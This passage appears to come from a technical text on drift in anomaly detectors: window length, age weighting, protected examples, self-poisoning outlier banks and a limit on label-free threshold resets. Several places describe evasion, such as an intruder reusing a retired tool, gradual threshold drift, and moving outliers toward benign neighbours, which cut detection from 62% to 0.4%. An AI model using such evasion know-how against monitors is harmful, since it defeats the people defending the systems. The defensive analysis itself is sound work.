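A sliding window keeps only recent inputs, such as those from the last 30 days. It follows lasting changes without any labels, but it forgets harmless events that occur less often. If an event happens at random, once every *T* days on average, the chance that a window of *W* days contains no example of it is

exp(−*W*/*T*)

For an event that happens once in 90 days, a 30-day window contains no example exp(−30/90) = 72% of the time. The event therefore keeps looking new, however many times reviewers have cleared it. A nearest-neighbour detector that uses the fifth neighbour needs at least five copies, which takes a much longer window:

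| Window | No past example | Fewer than five past examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 72% | More than 99% |
| 90 days | 37% | More than 99% |
| 180 days | 14% | 95% |
| 1 year | 1.7% | 62% |
| 2 years | 0.03% | 9% |

Suppose a large company has 3,000 different harmless events of this kind, and about 33 occur each day. With a 30-day window, 24 of those 33 have no past example, compared with fewer than one a day with a one-year window.

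Many rare events follow a calendar, which makes it easier to choose the window length. If a job runs exactly every 90 days, a 30-day window never contains the previous run, while a 100-day window always does. A sensible starting point is therefore a window slightly longer than the company's longest regular cycle, or about 13 months if that cycle is a yearly tax deadline.

A long window doesn't necessarily make the monitor slower to accept a common new use as normal. If a new app starts supplying 10% of traffic, after 30 days it makes up 10% of a 30-day window and 0.8% of a one-year window. With the logarithmic score used earlier for server logs, its messages score 3.3 with the shorter window and 6.9 with the longer one, both below an alert threshold of 15. However, a long window also makes behaviour the company has abandoned look normal for longer. With a one-year window, an intruder could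 avoid raising an alert by using a remote-access tool that administrators stopped using ten months ago.

### Keeping everything, fading and protecting

This drawback is greatest when a detector keeps all past inputs, and more history can make its results worse. Dragoi and colleagues trained a small language model on traffic from 2006–2007, then trained new versions on longer periods, up to 2006–2010. The longer history lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.82 on traffic from 2013, and from 0.29 to 0.21 on traffic from 2014. Results for 2011 hardly changed. The added years may have broadened what the model treated as normal to include more of the later attacks, but the researchers didn't test this. In Han and colleagues' log tests, retraining on old and new inputs together also removed few false alarms.

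Another option is to give old inputs less weight. With a half-life of *h* days, an input that is *t* days old counts as 2^(−*t*/*h*) of a new one. A 90-day-old input then counts as one-eighth if the half-life is 30 days. This avoids the sudden loss at the edge of a window, but the alert threshold creates an edge of its own. If the total weight of the reference data is *M*, an event that occurred once, *t* days ago, scores

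log₂ *M* + *t*/*h*

It crosses a threshold *S* once *t* exceeds *h*·(*S* − log₂ *M*). In a log with 10,000 records a day and a half-life of 30 days, *M* is about 433,000 and log₂ *M* is about 18.7. With a threshold of 20, the event counts as normal for only 38 days. Raising the threshold to 22 extends this to 98 days, but also lets rarer events of every other kind pass without an alert. Changing the half-life or the volume of traffic has a similar side effect, so a team that adjusts any of these numbers should recalculate how long a single example lasts.

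A protected set solves the problem more directly. The team keeps a short window of ordinary traffic and permanently stores a few examples of each rare event that a reviewer has cleared. For the company with 3,000 such events, storing five examples of each takes up only 15,000 records.

| Reference data | Harmless job every 90 days | Behaviour the company has retired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last 30 days | Looks new on every run | Looks new after 30 days |
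| Everything | Familiar after enough runs | Stays normal |
| Weighted by age | Depends on the threshold | Fades gradually |
| Last 30 days and a protected set | Familiar once protected | Looks new, unless still protected |

The protected examples belong in the reference data, where they lower the scores of similar inputs. If the team put them in the calibration data instead, they would raise the threshold for everything, as the Welsh messages did in the conformal example. Each example also needs a review date, because a job may end and an attacker may copy it. Choosing old examples automatically doesn't replace protecting specific ones. OWAD, for example, keeps old examples that help reproduce recent scores, so it might drop those from a quarterly job that didn't run during the recent sample.

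### Detectors that add to their own reference data

Some detectors update their reference data automatically. One design adds the most normal-looking new inputs to a bank of normal examples. Another adds the strangest-looking ones to a bank of supposed outliers, and later inputs that resemble those outliers get higher anomaly scores. The first design can follow gradual change, but it won't add a harmless input that looks completely new, because that input doesn't look normal enough. An attacker can also exploit gradual updates, as in the earlier example of slightly odd inputs that slowly move a threshold.

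*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) analyses how mistakes accumulate in such banks. It is a preprint by one independent author and hasn't been peer reviewed. Its experiments need replication, but readers can check its main formulas by hand.

Suppose a bank of supposed outliers wrongly stores a harmless input. Similar harmless inputs now resemble a known outlier, so they score higher and are more likely to enter the bank too. Write ρ for the bank's impurity, the share of its contents that are there by mistake. Balachandran found that the share of mistakes among new additions was close to a straight line:

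share of new additions that are wrong = *a* + *b*·ρ

Here *a* is the error rate with a clean bank, and *b* measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. If the new additions contain a larger share of mistakes than the bank, impurity rises, and if they contain a smaller share, it falls. It settles where the two are equal:

ρ = *a* + *b*·ρ, so ρ = *a*/(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8, half the bank eventually consists of mistakes, five times the error rate with a clean bank. If *a* + *b* is 1 or more, new additions contain a larger share of mistakes than the bank does until the whole bank is mistakes. For example, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.95, the formula gives 200%, which in practice means 100%.

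### Why rare harm fills the bank with harmless inputs

Balachandran measured these numbers in 96 settings, which combined image, text and document models with different kinds of familiar and unfamiliar data. For the bank of supposed outliers, *b* was between 0.93 and 0.96 in every setting. According to the preprint, *a* was always large enough for mistakes to fill the bank completely, but its pooled values, *a* = 0.048 and *b* = 0.947, give an impurity of 91%. Because 1 − *b* is so small, slight changes in *b* change the prediction a lot. A *b* of 0.937 would give 76%, and 0.957 would give 100%. The measured impurity was above 90%, so the bank was nearly useless even if mistakes did not fill it completely.

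Those averages combine streams with very different shares of outliers. Balachandran also reports *a* and *b* for each share, and the last column below is calculated from them.

| Outliers in the stream | *a* | *b* | Predicted impurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When outliers are rare, *b* is close to zero, so past mistakes hardly matter. The bank fills with harmless inputs because the detector adds a fixed share of every batch, whether or not it contains outliers. Suppose the detector adds the seven strangest inputs from each batch of 64. If 1% of inputs are outliers, a batch contains 0.64 of them on average, so at least 91% of the additions are mistakes even if the score ranks every outlier above every harmless input. If the outliers arrive in bursts that fill whole batches, 99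 batches in 100 contain none and about 99% of the additions are mistakes.

In streams with bursts and at most 10% outliers, the bank of supposed outliers lowered the AUROC by 0.163 on average, compared with the same detector without updates. (The preprint's abstract gives 0.163 as the maximum, but its results give it as the mean, and the loss reached 0.41 in one setting.) In a repeat with new random seeds, the average loss was 0.114. With 1% outliers in bursts, the detector did worse in all 96 settings. The loss grew with the share of each batch added to the bank, from 0.08 at 5% to 0.37 at 50%.

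The bank of normal examples lost only 0.026. When outliers are rare, most inputs that look normal are normal, so the bank makes few mistakes. Balachandran also found that adding thousands of truly normal examples changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. But the tests included no new kinds of harmless input, and those are the main reason a team would update its reference data.

The preprint also reports that in all 96 settings its theory correctly predicted the share of outliers at which a bank fails. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Balachandran defines that point as the lowest share at which at least half the bank would be mistakes. Since the banks were worst at 1%, the lowest share tested, that point will usually be 1%, and the prediction only had to be right within a factor of about three.

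### Judging additions against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy is to keep a separate reserve of benign inputs that never changes. The detector compares each candidate with this reserve instead of the bank, so inputs admitted by mistake don't affect later decisions. Instead of using a fixed share, it requires a conformal p-value of about 0.006 or less, and a much lower one when few inputs in the batch look strange. With this rule, impurity never exceeded 11% in the main tests.

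This is partly because the rule adds very few inputs to the bank. In the main configuration, with a reserve of 1,500 inputs and batches of 64, the rule's formula requires at least nine inputs in a batch to have p-values at or near the minimum before any of them can enter. The same problem stopped the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from flagging isolated inputs. A single harmful input would therefore never enter the bank, though a burst of them could.

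The clean bank didn't improve detection either. Dividing a fixed limit on false alarms between the bank and the frozen score lowered the detection rate by a median of 11 percentage points, compared with using the frozen score alone. Balachandran reports this and claims only that the method is safe. A monitor for rare harms would be simpler without a bank of supposed outliers.

The reserve also has to resemble current benign traffic. In these experiments, it came from the same data as the benign test inputs. If the reserve were old, a burst of Welsh messages would look like a burst of outliers and could enter the bank.

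Old reference data also causes false alarms. When Balachandran set a threshold for 10% false alarms on training data and left it unchanged, the actual rate averaged 19.4%. With a threshold set on current benign inputs, the rate was 10.0%. The new inputs had more varied features than the training inputs. Some of the excess false alarms may come from calibrating on training data, as in the deepfake tests, rather than from drift over time.

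### Resetting the threshold without labels

If a team knows that at most a share π of its traffic is harmful, it can set the threshold on recent traffic without labelling any of it. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, it flags no more than α(1 − π) of all inputs. With α = 10% and π = 5%, that is 9.5% of traffic. Even if every flagged input were benign, the team would flag at most 9.5 of every 95 benign inputs, or 10%.

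Balachandran's version adds a margin for sampling error and usually estimates π from the traffic. In 1,695 tests where the old threshold had raised too many false alarms, it lowered the false alarm rate to 4.2% on average. But its median detection rate was only 67% of what a threshold based on labelled data achieved. The estimate of π can be too low if many harmful inputs look ordinary. A team can avoid that risk by choosing a maximum for π in advance, but the limit on false alarms then fails if an attack pushes π above that maximum.

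### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Some of this lost detection is unavoidable. Suppose a detector's old threshold flags 10% of benign inputs, and a new batch of 10,000 inputs contains more high scores than before. Two different situations could produce exactly the same scores:

- **Harmless drift.** All 10,000 inputs are benign, but high-scoring ones have become more common.
- **Attack.** 9,500 inputs are benign and score as before. The other 500 are harmful, and their scores follow the same distribution as those of the highest-scoring 10% of benign inputs.

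In both cases, 1,450 inputs exceed the old threshold (10% of 9,500, plus 500). Without labels, any method must choose its new threshold the same way in both. If it must keep false alarms to 10% even when the change is harmless, it can flag at most 1,000 of the 1,450, or 69%. In the attack, harmful and benign scores above the old threshold have the same distribution, so flagging 69% of these inputs catches about 69% of the harmful ones.

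For the general formula, let *u* be the share of inputs above the old threshold that are also above the new one. In the attack, the detection rate is *u*. Under harmless drift, the false-alarm rate is *u* times the share of all inputs above the old threshold, which is π + α(1 − π). Keeping that product at or below α gives

detection rate ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π))

With α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.10/0.145 = 0.69. Setting the threshold below the old one can't avoid this limit, because it would flag more than 10% of inputs under harmless drift.

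When harmful inputs are rare, the ceiling is approximately 1/(1 + π/α), where π is the share of inputs that are harmful and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. In the service described at the start, where one input in 10,000 is harmful, a false-alarm rate of one in 11,000 gives a ceiling of 48%. The ceiling is higher when false alarms far outnumber harmful inputs, but reviewers then have to read far more alerts.

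The ceiling limits what a method can guarantee in the worst case. A detector can exceed it when harmful inputs score well above rare benign ones, as they did in some of Balachandran's tests. Attackers can try to prevent that. In one experiment, Balachandran moved each outlier a quarter of the way towards its nearest benign neighbour in feature space, and the detection rate fell from 62% to 22%. When the outliers were moved nine-tenths of the way, the rate was 0.4%. False alarms never increased, so monitoring them would not have revealed the attack.

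The argument has support outside the preprint. Balachandran traces the technique of comparing two indistinguishable situations to a 1965 work by the statistician Peter Huber. Han and colleagues noted in 2023 that an anomaly detector can't distinguish normal drift from a real anomaly, which is why OWAD uses labels from people. Dragoi and colleagues' network data contain a natural example, in which later attacks resembled earlier normal traffic. The exact ceiling follows from the derivation above and doesn't depend on Balachandran's experiments.

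The team can tell the two situations apart by labelling a few inputs. In the attack, about a third of the 1,450 inputs above the old threshold are harmful. If reviewers read ten of them at random and always recognise harm, they have only about a 1.5% chance of finding no harmful inputs. Finding none would be good evidence that the change is benign, and the team could then add the new inputs to its reference data. If a smaller share were harmful, as with the chatbot's unfamiliar message format, the team would need many more labels.
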